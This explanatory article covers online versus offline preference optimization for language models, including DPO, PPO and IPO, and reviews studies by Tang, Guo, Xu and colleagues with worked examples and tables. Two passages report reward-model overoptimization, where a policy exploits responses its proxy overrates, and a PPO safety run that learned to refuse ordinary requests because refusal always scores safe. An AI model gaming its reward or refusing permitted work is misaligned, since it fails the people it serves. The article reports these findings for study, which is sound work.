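# On-Policy Sampling in Preference Optimization: When Online Training Beats Offline Training, and Why

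## What do online, offline and on-policy mean here?

Preference optimization trains a language model to produce responses that people, or another AI system, judge to be better. It comes after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text, and usually after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which it learns to imitate good answers. In offline training, developers collect responses and judgments first and then train the model on that fixed set. In online training, the model keeps writing new responses as it learns, and a scoring model or some other judge rates them during training.

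Online training takes more time and compute, since generating text during training is slow and the scorer is usually another large model. But it tends to produce better models. The reason is not obvious, because in many set-ups developers trained the scorer on the same judgments that the offline method uses.

The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is online. The best-known offline method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* in May 2023. It needs neither the scorer nor the sampling. Lambert, in *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF, recalls that many groups were then struggling to get open replications of RLHF running at all. They took until the autumn to find data and settings that made DPO work, and people debated fiercely which approach was better.

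Both camps take their terms from reinforcement learning (RL), the study of agents that learn by trying things and receiving rewards. The language model is a *policy*, which assigns a probability to every possible response y given a prompt x. That probability is the product of the probabilities of the response's tokens (words or pieces of words), each conditioned on the prompt and the tokens before it. The *reference policy* is the model before preference training, usually the SFT model.

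### From comparisons to a reward

Preference optimization trains on pairs of responses to the same prompt. A labeller reads the prompt and both responses and picks the better one. We call the preferred response $y_w$ and the other $y_l$. Labellers are asked to compare responses because, according to Rafailov and colleagues, relative judgments are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations.

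To learn from such choices one needs an account of how they arise. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each response has a hidden reward r, and that the chance of a labeller preferring one response to another depends on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

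If two responses have equal rewards, the labeller is equally likely to prefer either. If the rewards differ by 1, the labeller prefers the higher-reward response about 73% of the time, and if they differ by 2, about 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt changes nothing. DPO depends on this property. The model is a simplification, and Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), who use it for most of their analysis in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, grant that it is not a reasonable assumption once a dataset pools many raters.

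A *reward model* is an estimate of r. To build one, developers typically take the SFT model, replace the part that outputs next-token probabilities with a layer that outputs one number, and train the result to score winners above losers. This training is ordinary classification, and its loss is the negative log-probability of the labellers' choices, $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, averaged over the pairs.

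### The objective and its exact solution

Given a reward model, one could train the policy to score as high as possible. In practice that goes wrong, because the reward model is accurate only for responses resembling those it learned from, and an unconstrained policy can drift to where the scores are high and meaningless. It can also collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. So the standard objective charges the policy for moving away from the reference:

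$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The objective is the expected reward minus beta times the KL divergence of the policy from the reference. The KL divergence is the average, over responses sampled from the policy, of the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference's. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. The constant beta sets how strongly the objective penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference.

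This problem has a closed-form answer, and Lambert's derivation is easy to follow. Since the KL term is itself an average over the policy's responses, fold it into the first average, so that the policy maximizes the mean of $r - \beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. Divide by $-\beta$, which turns the maximum into a minimum, and move the reward inside the logarithm. What remains is the mean of $\log\big(\pi / (\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta})\big)$. That would be a KL divergence between the policy and the denominator, except that the denominator does not sum to one. Dividing it by its sum, called Z(x), repairs this and shifts the objective only by a constant. A KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero exactly when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is

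$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The optimum is the reference policy with each response's probability multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward, then rescaled.

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, a, b and c. The reference policy gives them probabilities 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. Response a has reward 1, the other two have reward 0, and beta is 1. Then Z is 0.45 × 2.718 + 0.45 + 0.10, or about 1.773.

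| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Optimal probability | Log of optimal over reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.45 | 1 | 0.69 | +0.427 |
| b | 0.45 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.573 |
| c | 0.10 | 0 | 0.06 | −0.573 |

The optimum still gives b a quarter of the probability, even though b has a reward of 0. Putting all the probability on a would give the full reward of 1 but incur a KL penalty of about 0.80, for a net of 0.20. That is less than the untrained reference's 0.45 and the optimum's 0.57. With beta at 0.1, the penalty would hardly matter, and a would get more than 99.9% of the probability.

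### DPO: the same problem without the reward model

Rafailov and colleagues read the formula for the optimum backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

Nobody can compute Z for a real language model, since the sum runs over every possible response. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and Z is the same in both, so it cancels. In the three-response case, the log-ratios of a and b are 0.427 and −0.573, so the margin between them is 1, which equals the difference in their rewards.

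So one can put the policy itself where the reward model would have gone. The quantity $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy in training, is the *implicit reward*. Call it $\hat r_\theta(x,y)$. Fitting it to the labellers' choices gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

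The DPO loss is the reward model's loss with the implicit reward in place of the explicit one. Training needs no sampling, only the probabilities that the policy and the reference model assign to responses already in the dataset.

Each update raises the log-probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser, and its weight is larger the more the implicit reward favours the loser. At the start the policy equals the reference, so every implicit reward is zero and every pair has weight one half. Suppose labellers compare a with b many times and pick a 73% of the time, as a reward difference of 1 implies. When the implicit reward of a exceeds that of b by 1, the 73% of pairs that a won each have weight 0.27, and the 27% that b won each have weight 0.73. The updates then cancel, and training settles at the right margin. However, comparisons of a and b alone don't determine the share of c.

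### PPO and GRPO

The older online methods pursue the same objective by trial and error. In proximal policy optimization (PPO), the policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and a value network estimates what score to expect. The update makes the response's tokens more probable where the result was above the estimate and less probable where it was below, and it clips changes that grow too large. The value network is typically about as large as the policy, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), so it takes a lot of memory and compute. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), removes the value network. The policy instead writes a group of responses to each prompt, 64 in that work, and the group's average score serves as the baseline. If one answer in a group of four is correct and the scores are 1, 0, 0, 0, subtracting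 the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives the correct answer +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) attributes the large groups to this design, since GRPO values a response only by comparing it with the others for the same prompt.

Both methods have to sample, and both lower the probability of some responses. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues call this lowering a *negative gradient* in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024). DPO has one too, because it lowers the probability of the rejected response. Filtered fine-tuning has no negative gradient. The model writes several responses, a scorer keeps the best or a checker keeps the correct ones, and the model trains to imitate only those, so the discarded responses play no part in the update.

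### Three choices under one word

Researchers do not agree on what "online" and "on-policy" mean. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, define both strictly. Learning is on-policy when both responses in a pair come from the current policy, and online when, in addition, a judge labels them as they are generated. By that definition, even a dataset generated by the reference policy stops being on-policy after the first update, because the policy has changed. Yet the paper's table of methods lists iterative DPO as generating responses on-policy, although those responses can be a whole training round old. Tajwar and colleagues use a still looser definition, which counts methods as on-policy even if they take many gradient steps on each batch of samples. A survey by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Large Language Model Post-Training*,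 uses "on-policy" and "off-policy" to describe where the responses come from, and "online" and "offline" to describe whether new data are added during training.

The following definitions avoid most of the confusion. *On-policy data* are responses from the policy being trained, in its current state or close to it. *Offline training* uses a set of responses that developers fixed before training began, whoever wrote them. *Online training* samples responses from the current policy at every step. *Semi-online training* samples them from a copy of the policy that receives the latest weights only once every several steps. When that interval is a whole round, the method is usually called iterative training.

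Even with the words settled, a move from offline to online usually bundles three decisions.

One distinction is where the responses come from. In the original DPO pipeline, the reference policy generates them and people label them, but Rafailov and colleagues acknowledge that developers would rather reuse public datasets, whose responses may come from quite different models. Guo and colleagues found that GPT-2 Large assigned clearly lower probability to responses from a PaLM 2 model than to its own. They distinguish this initial mismatch from a gradual one, which grows as training moves the policy away from its starting point. Rafailov and colleagues suggest reducing the initial mismatch by first fine-tuning on the preferred responses, but this doesn't address the gradual one.

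The labels for the responses may also come from different sources, such as people, a reward model fitted to the same pairs that the offline method uses, or a judge with knowledge from elsewhere. Guo and colleagues trained a very small PaLM 2 model on the judgments of a large one. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used an existing open reward model, Athene-RM-8B, for general instructions, and a program that compares the final answer with a known correct one for mathematics. These labellers add very different amounts of new information to training, and the choice of labeller probably matters most for interpreting a result.

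The remaining decision is how often to draw new responses. Lanchantin and colleagues describe this with s, the number of updates between refreshes of the generating model. Training is online at s = 1 and offline at s = ∞, and they also tested s = 5, 10 and 100. PPO can make a few updates on the same batch because it corrects for the difference between the policy that generated the responses and the one now learning from them. A longer interval can speed up training because the generator can produce responses in parallel without waiting for each update.

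The table classifies the main methods by their usual form. The last column describes the loss, which is separate from sampling, but comparisons between methods often vary both.

| Method | Who writes the responses | Who usually labels them | How often new ones arrive | Pushes some responses down? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | The reference policy, or other models when the dataset is public | People, sometimes a reward model or answer checker | Never | Yes |
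| Iterative DPO | The policy as it stood after the previous round | A reward model | Once a round | Yes |
| Online DPO | The current policy | A reward model, or a language model prompted to judge | Every step | Yes |
| PPO | The current policy, or a copy a few updates old | A reward model | Every one to several updates | Yes |
| GRPO | The current policy, in groups per prompt | A reward model or answer checker | Usually every update | Yes |
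| Filtered fine-tuning, offline | The reference policy | A reward model or answer checker | Never | No |
| Filtered fine-tuning, online or iterated | The current or a recent policy | A reward model or answer checker | Every step to once a round | No |

DPO appears in three rows because its loss can be used with pairs from any source. The same is true of IPO, a close relative that replaces the logistic loss with a squared error. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses IPO for this reason. The paper's online and offline versions use the same loss and set of hyperparameters but get their responses from different sources.

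Few comparisons change only one of these factors. Comparing off-the-shelf DPO with PPO can change who writes the responses, who labels them, how often they are refreshed and the loss, all at once. Guo and colleagues keep the loss fixed when they compare online with offline DPO, but the labels change from human choices offline to a much larger model's choices online, so online DPO could win because its labels are better. Lanchantin and colleagues come closer to testing the effect of freshness alone, because the starting model writes the responses in their offline run and the labeller is the same as in their online run.

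### The puzzle

In most of reinforcement learning, online training is expected to win because it provides new information. An agent that plays a game gets the true score for every new move it tries, so it learns things that no fixed record of old games contained. The same is true of training against a checker of mathematical answers. Tang and colleagues point out that learning from preferences is different when the reward model is trained on the same pairs that the offline method uses. The reward model's scores are estimates, and all its information about what people prefer is already in the dataset.

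Suppose the true reward difference between responses a and b is 1 but, by bad luck, labellers picked a only 65 times in 100. A reward model fitted to those choices puts the difference at about 0.62. However many more times the policy generates a and b, the error of 0.38 will remain, because sampling adds no new human judgements. For this reason, Tajwar and colleagues classify online preference training as a form of *offline* reinforcement learning, in which the agent practises against a model that it learned from old data.

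Swamy and colleagues make the point with information theory. By the data processing inequality, neither passing the pairs through a reward model nor sampling from the policy can add information about human preferences, and the reward model can lose some. DPO aims at the same objective but trains on the pairs directly, so the online method should at best match offline DPO. They prove that under idealized assumptions both methods reach the same policy, then test this in an experiment that matches those assumptions as closely as they could. The reward model started from the same SFT checkpoint as the DPO policy and trained on the same pairs. The policy generated 25 responses to each prompt in the dataset, and the responses the reward model scored highest and lowest became the new winner and loser. The optimizer, loss and hyperparameters were the same as in the offline run. The online version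 still performed clearly better.

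## How large is the gap when only the source of the responses changes?

Tang and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran the most thorough early test. They gave an online and an offline method the same comparisons, loss and starting model, and compared them on four tasks. Online training reached higher peak performance on all four. They then tested five explanations for the gap and found that most did not account for it.

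### A test with a known standard of quality

An experiment like this has to measure the true quality of many policies, and human judgments are too expensive for that. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model instead of human judges. This *gold* model had 6 billion parameters and labelled pairs of responses. They trained smaller *proxy* models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels, then trained a policy against a proxy and tracked the policy's gold score. The gold score rose at first and later fell, because the policy increasingly produced responses that the proxy overrated. This decline is called *overoptimization*.

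Tang and colleagues borrowed this setup. They used four public sets of comparisons: OpenAI's summarization data, Anthropic's helpfulness data, Anthropic's harmlessness data, and Chat Arena, where users compare two chatbots' answers side by side. They trained an 11-billion-parameter preference model from Google's T5 family on the original choices, then used it to relabel all the pairs. A preference model takes both responses together and outputs the probability that one is better. In the offline runs, a policy with 770 million parameters trained directly on the relabelled pairs. In the online runs, a proxy preference model, also with 770 million parameters, was first trained on those pairs. The policy then generated its own pairs, and the proxy labelled them.

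The offline policy was trained on labels from the gold model, which was also used for the final evaluation, while the online policy was trained on labels from an imperfect copy of that model. On label quality alone, offline training should have done better.

Both methods minimized the IPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right]$$

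The two logarithms are the same log-ratios that DPO uses. IPO sets a target for the difference between them and penalizes deviations in either direction. The main runs use a beta of 0.1, which makes the target 5. At that target, the ratio of the winner's probability to the loser's is about 148 times what it was under the reference policy. The DPO loss has no such target and keeps falling as the difference grows.

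The researchers also varied the learning rate, beta and length (4,000 or 20,000 steps) of the offline runs and pooled the results, but they used a single configuration for the online runs.

Tang and colleagues fine-tuned their starting policy on both the winning and the losing responses from all four datasets, so it already produced text much like the offline data. This removed most of the initial mismatch between the policy and the data, leaving mainly the mismatch that develops gradually during training. A developer who uses a public dataset of responses from unrelated models might well see a larger gap.

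### KL distance as a budget

Every run eventually overoptimizes, so at a fixed training step one method could be near its peak quality and the other well past it. Tang and colleagues therefore compared how much quality each method gained at equal KL divergence from the starting model.

The idea comes from Gao and colleagues, who wrote d for the square root of the KL divergence and found that two simple curves fit the gold score R:

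$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta\log d)$$

Here α and β are fitted constants, and this β is unrelated to the one in the training loss. In best-of-n sampling, the model generates n responses and the proxy selects the one it scores highest. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and then falls. Offline methods follow a similar pattern even though they have no explicit proxy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the RL curve to DPO and its relatives, using win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of gold scores, and finds a good fit.

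In the experiment by Tang and colleagues, online training generally had a higher win rate than offline training at the same KL divergence, and its best policies did better than the best offline ones on every task. The difference was clear on summarization and helpfulness and smaller on Chat Arena and harmlessness. They measured win rates against a fixed, very strong opponent, a policy trained online against the gold model itself. They plotted the results as curves without tabulating them, so there is no single number for the size of the gap.

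Gao and colleagues advise against using KL to compare how much different algorithms have optimized. In their runs, PPO used far more KL than best-of-n sampling for the same amount of optimization. A policy can also change in ways unrelated to reward, which increases KL without affecting quality. An offline curve that is lower at equal KL might therefore partly reflect these extra changes. The curves' peaks are firmer evidence, because stretching the KL axis doesn't change their height.

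Nor is KL a measure of compute, and Tang and colleagues deliberately left the extra cost of online training out of the comparison.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how large a KL budget a given amount of preference data can support. In their model, the rewards of different responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation s. If M is the number of comparisons, K the KL budget and p the chance that a given response is a candidate answer to a given prompt, then

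$$\text{gain in true reward} \;\le\; s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

With 30,000 comparisons and p set to 1, the logarithm is about 11, so a KL budget above 11 can't raise the ceiling. With ten times as many comparisons, the logarithm is 13.3 and the ceiling is only about 10% higher. The bound holds however the comparisons are used, so in this model online training could outperform offline training only by coming closer to the ceiling they share.

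The experiments used a 70B gold model, proxies of 0.6B to 4B parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The peak gain grew roughly with the square root of log M, as predicted. But the experiments only selected or reweighted samples from a fixed model, without training a policy, so they don't directly compare online with offline training. Assuming independent rewards is also a severe restriction, because a comparison then gives no information about similar responses outside the dataset.

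### Replaying the online run's data

Coverage could explain the gap, because an online policy writes a wide range of responses as it changes, and the fixed dataset lacks them. Tang and colleagues tested this by saving every prompt, response and label from an online run and using them as an offline dataset.

A fresh policy trained on these data in the original order goes through the same updates as the online run and ends up as the same policy. The researchers checked this, which took care because losing one or two batches was enough to make the training curves diverge. They then trained a second policy on the same data in shuffled order, so a response from late in the online run might now come at the start, when the policy would hardly ever have generated it.

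With the IPO loss, shuffled replay did little better than ordinary offline training except on Chat Arena, where it came close to the online result. Light shuffling did no harm, which suggests that the responses can come from a slightly earlier version of the model.

This is the most informative experiment in the study because it holds so much fixed, including the labels, all of which the proxy had produced during the online run. On most tasks, the contents of the dataset therefore can't account for the gap, so the timing must matter. Why it matters is not entirely clear, because shuffling also moves weak responses from early in the run to the end of training, where they might do damage.

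### Would better responses help?

Another possible explanation is that the offline responses weren't good enough. To test this, Tang and colleagues had the final policy from the online run write both responses in every pair, then used the gold model to label them. Offline training on these pairs barely improved on the starting policy, even though the responses were excellent and the labels came from the true standard.

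This result conflicts with the theory of IPO, in which the ideal offline policy improves on whichever policy generated the data, within the limits of the KL penalty. Here the trained policy ended up far worse. Tang and colleagues suspect the theory's assumption that the policy generating the data gives some probability to every possible response, which a strong policy doesn't do in practice. In the three-response example from the previous section, comparing a with b left the probability of c undetermined. Similarly, a policy that learns which of two excellent responses is better may learn little about the mediocre ones it generates.

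They tried two more datasets to separate the effect of response quality from the effects of contrast within each pair and closeness to the starting policy. The table shows them alongside the others.

| Offline training data | Who labelled the pairs | Result with the IPO loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original pairs, which the starting policy had learned to imitate | Gold model | Hard for any other fixed set to beat consistently |
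| Shuffled replay of the online run | Proxy model | Little better than the original pairs, except on Chat Arena |
| Both responses from the final online policy (step 4,000) | Gold model | Barely better than the starting policy |
| One response from step 800, one from step 4,000 | Gold model | No better than the original pairs, despite the contrast |
| One response from the starting policy, one from step 800 | Gold model | About level with the original pairs, depending on the task |

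Closeness to the starting policy helped most. When a pair includes a response from that policy, the policy can learn about its own behaviour, at least early in training. High quality and strong contrast didn't make up for a lack of closeness.

### Good classifiers that write badly

A policy trained with IPO or DPO is also a classifier. Its choice between two responses is the one with the higher implicit reward. Perhaps online training works better because the proxy preference model is a better classifier than the policy and so gives better guidance.

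The proxy preference models reached 70 to 90% accuracy on their training pairs, while offline policies peaked at around 70%. The proxies also remained more accurate on responses from the online run, although their accuracy fell as the policy moved away from their training data. One likely advantage is that a preference model can process both responses together, whereas a policy's preference has to be inferred from the probability it assigns to each.

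Among the offline policies, however, accuracy at classifying pairs in the preference dataset had almost no correlation with win rate. The online policies wrote better responses but classified the dataset's pairs slightly less accurately than chance. All the policies did about as badly on pairs they had written themselves.

The probabilities help to explain this. In every run, the winning responses in the dataset became less probable during training, and they fell furthest in the offline runs. This can happen because the loss depends only on the difference between the changes in the two responses' log-probabilities. If the winner's log-probability falls by 2 and the loser's by 7, the margin is 5, which is exactly the target when beta is 0.1. The policy has then learned the comparison perfectly but is less likely to write either response. The lost probability must go to other responses, about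 which the pair contains no direct information. If those responses became likely, an online policy would soon sample them and the proxy would label them. Tang and colleagues note that this fall in probability depends on the dataset and that Tajwar and colleagues saw milder cases.

### A loss that only imitates, and larger policies

The contrastive loss, which trains the model toward one response and away from the other, might also have caused the gap. To test this, Tang and colleagues replaced it with a *best-of-2* loss, a form of filtered fine-tuning that keeps only the winner of each pair. Online training still beat ordinary offline training on two of three tasks, so the contrastive loss can't be the whole cause. On the third task, Chat Arena, the two were about equal, with offline training slightly ahead at high KL.

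In the replay test, however, shuffled replay matched online training with best-of-2. Coverage therefore seems a good explanation for a method that only imitates responses, while a method that also lowers the probability of some responses is more sensitive to when they appear in training. That fits the probability results, since lowering the probability of a response the policy would never have generated has hard-to-predict side effects.

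Finally, the researchers tested whether larger policies would eliminate the gap. They repeated the comparison on three tasks with policies of 3 billion and 11 billion parameters, keeping the proxy at 770 million. The best policies improved with size. The 3B policies peaked at about the same KL as the 770M ones, consistent with what Gao and colleagues found when they varied policy size. On two of the three tasks, increasing policy size closed much of the gap between shuffled replay and online training. The gap between ordinary offline and online training also shrank, but more slowly. These results are hard to extrapolate because the larger policies trained with smaller batches and for fewer steps, and three sizes are too few to show whether the gap would eventually close or level off.

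### When the labels change too

Guo and colleagues reported larger and more concrete wins a few months earlier, but they changed the labels as well as the source of the responses. Humans labelled the offline data, while PaLM 2-L, a much larger model than the policy, labelled the online data. The policy was PaLM 2-XS, the smallest PaLM 2 model in the study. At 128 pairs per step, 2,000 steps of training used 256,000 new judgments from the stronger model.

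Human raters then compared the resulting policies and scored each response from 1 to 5:

| Task and loss | Online wins | Ties | Offline wins | Quality, online and offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization, DPO | 63.7% | 28.6% | 7.7% | 3.95 and 3.46 |
| Helpfulness, DPO | 58.6% | 21.2% | 20.2% | 4.08 and 3.44 |
| Harmlessness, DPO | 60.3% | 35.9% | 3.8% | 4.41 and 3.57 |
| Summarization, IPO | 64.8% | 31.5% | 3.7% | 3.84 and 2.93 |
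| Summarization, SLiC | 71.4% | 27.0% | 1.6% | 3.85 and 3.23 |

SLiC is another contrastive loss, which stops widening the margin between the preferred and rejected responses once it is large enough. The online policies tended to write longer responses, which raters often like, but they also scored higher than the offline policies when the responses were of similar length.

The gap also depended on which model labelled the responses. The researchers repeated the summarization experiment with smaller labellers and used another model, Gemini Pro, to judge the results. Online DPO beat offline DPO 82% of the time with PaLM 2-L as labeller, 47% with the mid-sized PaLM 2-S, and 36% with PaLM 2-XS, which is the same size as the policy. Sampling stayed online throughout, so the change of labeller alone turned a large win into a loss. A weak labeller did better on the helpfulness task, where a PaLM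 2-S policy trained on PaLM 2-XS's labels still beat offline DPO 59% of the time, compared with 89% with PaLM 2-L.

Guo and colleagues also trained a policy by standard RLHF, which comes closer to the puzzle because the policy sampled online but received no new preferences. Its reward model was fitted to the same human comparisons that offline DPO used. Human raters gave its summaries 3.38 on average, slightly below offline DPO's 3.46. This is a counterexample to any claim that online sampling always helps, though a limited one, because RLHF and DPO also differ in their losses. Online DPO with a frozen reward model also did poorly. Gemini Pro preferred it less than 30% of the time to online DPO in which PaLM 2-L chose between responses directly. The researchers attribute this to reward models becoming less reliable as the policy moves away from the responses they were trained on.

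In *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024) kept the source of preferences fixed. They trained a 3B preference model on about 93,000 existing comparisons of summaries and used it to label the responses of a 770M policy. With PaLM 2 as judge, the online versions of both DPO and IPO clearly beat the offline versions across a range of regularization strengths. The paper shows this comparison as curves in an appendix, and its table of win rates covers only online methods. In that table, online IPO beat online DPO 61% of the time, so the choice of loss also mattered.

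Their set-up favoured online training, as they say, because the fine-tuned starting policy could already write good summaries. The prompts also favoured it, because the online policy trained on the same kind of text that appeared in the final test. Online training and the test used different articles from XSum, a news summarization dataset, whereas the preference pairs came from Reddit posts.

The same paper raises a subtler problem for experiments with IPO, which is that changing the source of the responses also changes the goal of training. The ideal offline IPO policy multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that grows with its chance of beating a response from the policy that generated the data. In online IPO the opponent is the current policy, so training becomes a game that the policy plays against itself.

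The effect can be large. Suppose two responses have rewards of 4 and 5 under the Bradley-Terry model, the reference policy gives them equal probability, and beta is 0.1. Against typical dataset responses with reward 0, they win 98.2% and 99.3% of the time, so the ideal offline policy makes the better one only about 1.1 times as probable as the other. Against responses with reward 4 from an improved online policy, they win 50% and 73% of the time, and the ratio rises to about 10.

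This could account for part of the gap that Tang and colleagues measured, but probably not all of it. When they used data from the final online policy, the opponent was strong, and offline training still failed. Calandriello and colleagues also show that, under the Bradley-Terry model, the usual RLHF solution remains a stationary point when DPO is trained online, so DPO doesn't have this problem. Yet Swamy and colleagues also found a gap using DPO.

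### Newer and larger models

These policies are tiny and old by 2026 standards. Tang and colleagues used encoder-decoder models and evaluated them on prompts from the training set, so they did not test whether the advantage holds on new prompts. They also acknowledge that stronger models might change some of the conclusions.

*Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills* (2025) makes a similar comparison with more recent models, training Llama 3 models to respond to people seeking counselling. Some runs used DPO on a fixed preference dataset, while others used pairs generated by the starting model, with the winner and loser chosen by a reward model of the same size trained on that dataset. Training on the model's own responses gave consistently higher win rates at 3B parameters, but only matched the best offline checkpoints at 8B. At both sizes, win rates in the offline runs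 rose and then fell, while those in the other runs were steadier, so stopping at the wrong time would reduce performance more with offline data.

The second method, which the paper calls online, is offline training on initially on-policy data by the definitions used here, because the starting model generated all the pairs before training. Repeated rounds of sampling did much better, but the 8B result does not show how continuous sampling would have compared.

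In other recent work, Lanchantin and colleagues vary the refresh interval on an 8B model. *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) uses one preference model to label both a model's own responses and those of other models. It tests Llama-3-8B-Instruct and two smaller or older systems.

Outside language, *How to Spend Your Oracle Budget* (2026) compares online and offline DPO for protein structure prediction, giving each the same number of labels. With 100 labels, the two performed about equally. With 1,000, online DPO averaged 0.71 on a structural similarity scale with a maximum of 1, while offline DPO stayed between 0.55 and 0.57 however many labels it had. The test covered only one protein. Each label also gave real information about a new structure, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, where an advantage for online training is much less surprising.

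## Does PPO beat DPO when both are tuned, and at what cost?

Developers who choose between PPO and DPO are usually choosing a combination of sampling, labels and loss. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, compared the two combinations on dialogue and programming tasks and concluded that PPO performed better in all cases. They also tested iterative DPO, with labels from a reward model or a set of program tests.

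| Task and starting model | Measure | SFT | Offline DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's dialogue data, Llama 2 7B | Score from a separate reward model | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
| APPS, introductory problems, Code Llama 34B | Solved with five programs | 38.6% | not run | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| APPS, competition problems, Code Llama 34B | Solved with five programs | 3.9% | not run | 3.7% | 9.1% |
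| CodeContests, Code Llama 34B | Solved with ten submissions chosen from 1,000 programs | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

APPS and CodeContests are collections of programming problems with tests that check whether a program works.

The dialogue result is less decisive than the scores suggest. When GPT-4 compared the two models' answers to 100 queries, it preferred PPO 42 times and offline DPO 30 times, with 28 ties. If the models were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in five. PPO beat iterative DPO 36 to 28. Human raters also preferred PPO to offline DPO, by 45 to 29.

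On code the margins are much larger, but the comparison is less relevant to the puzzle of this subject because PPO learns from tests whether each new program works, so sampling brings in new information. Offline DPO also scored zero on CodeContests because its training run broke down. Xu and colleagues report that the model produced many meaningless snippets after one epoch (one pass through the data). That failure counts seriously against DPO with those settings, but it is a poor estimate of the usual gap. PPO did not always help either. At 7 billion parameters, it solved 29.4% of the introductory APPS problems, while the SFT model it started from solved 30.0%.

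### How much the starting model and the data matter

Changing the starting model could greatly change the gap between PPO and DPO. Starting from a 13B Code Llama fine-tuned on programming problems, DPO solved an average of 12.8% of APPS problems and PPO solved 15.1%. Without that fine-tuning, PPO still solved 13.8%, but DPO fell to 0.24%.

The safety experiment depends heavily on which pairs the models train on. Xu and colleagues used a dataset that labels each response as safe or unsafe and also records which response is more helpful. In their main results for Llama 2 7B, PPO was safe 99.5% of the time and scored 1.69 for helpfulness relative to an existing model, while DPO was safe 95.8% of the time and scored −2.86. But that DPO run used only pairs with one safe and one unsafe response, and the PPO run used all the pairs. The appendix gives results for both methods under each filter:

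| Training pairs | DPO: helpfulness and share safe | PPO: helpfulness and share safe |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | −1.62, 71.8% | 1.69, 99.5% |
| Without pairs where both responses are unsafe | 2.46, 80.8% | 5.88, 92.6% |
| Only pairs with one safe and one unsafe response | −2.86, 95.8% | −8.04, 94.9% |

PPO clearly beats DPO in the first two rows, but DPO is better on both measures in the last. Xu and colleagues explain that a reward model trained only on these pairs learns only about safety, and PPO then trains the policy to refuse because a refusal is always safe. A separate reward model can therefore hurt when its training data omit something that matters.

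The starting points in the first row also differ, though in DPO's favour, because only the DPO model had extra fine-tuning on safe responses. With the same fine-tuning, PPO's helpfulness rose to 4.47.

### The settings that made PPO work

PPO has a reputation for being hard to tune, and the code experiments bear it out. With a batch of 64 responses, the 34B model's score on introductory APPS problems fell from 38.6% before training to 18.0% after it. Xu and colleagues then added three changes in turn:

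- *Advantage normalization* rescales the differences between actual and expected scores within each batch, so that a few extreme ones don't dominate the update. It brought the score back to 38.1%.
- A batch of 512 raised it to 42.3%.
- A reference model that slowly follows the policy, as a moving average of its weights, raised it to 44.4%.

Careful tuning was decisive for code but made little difference in dialogue, where the same three changes together raised the score only from 0.706 to 0.718 and even untuned PPO beat both forms of DPO.

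The moving reference may have made the comparison unfair, because offline DPO kept a fixed one. When the reference follows the policy, the policy can move further from its starting point for the same KL penalty.

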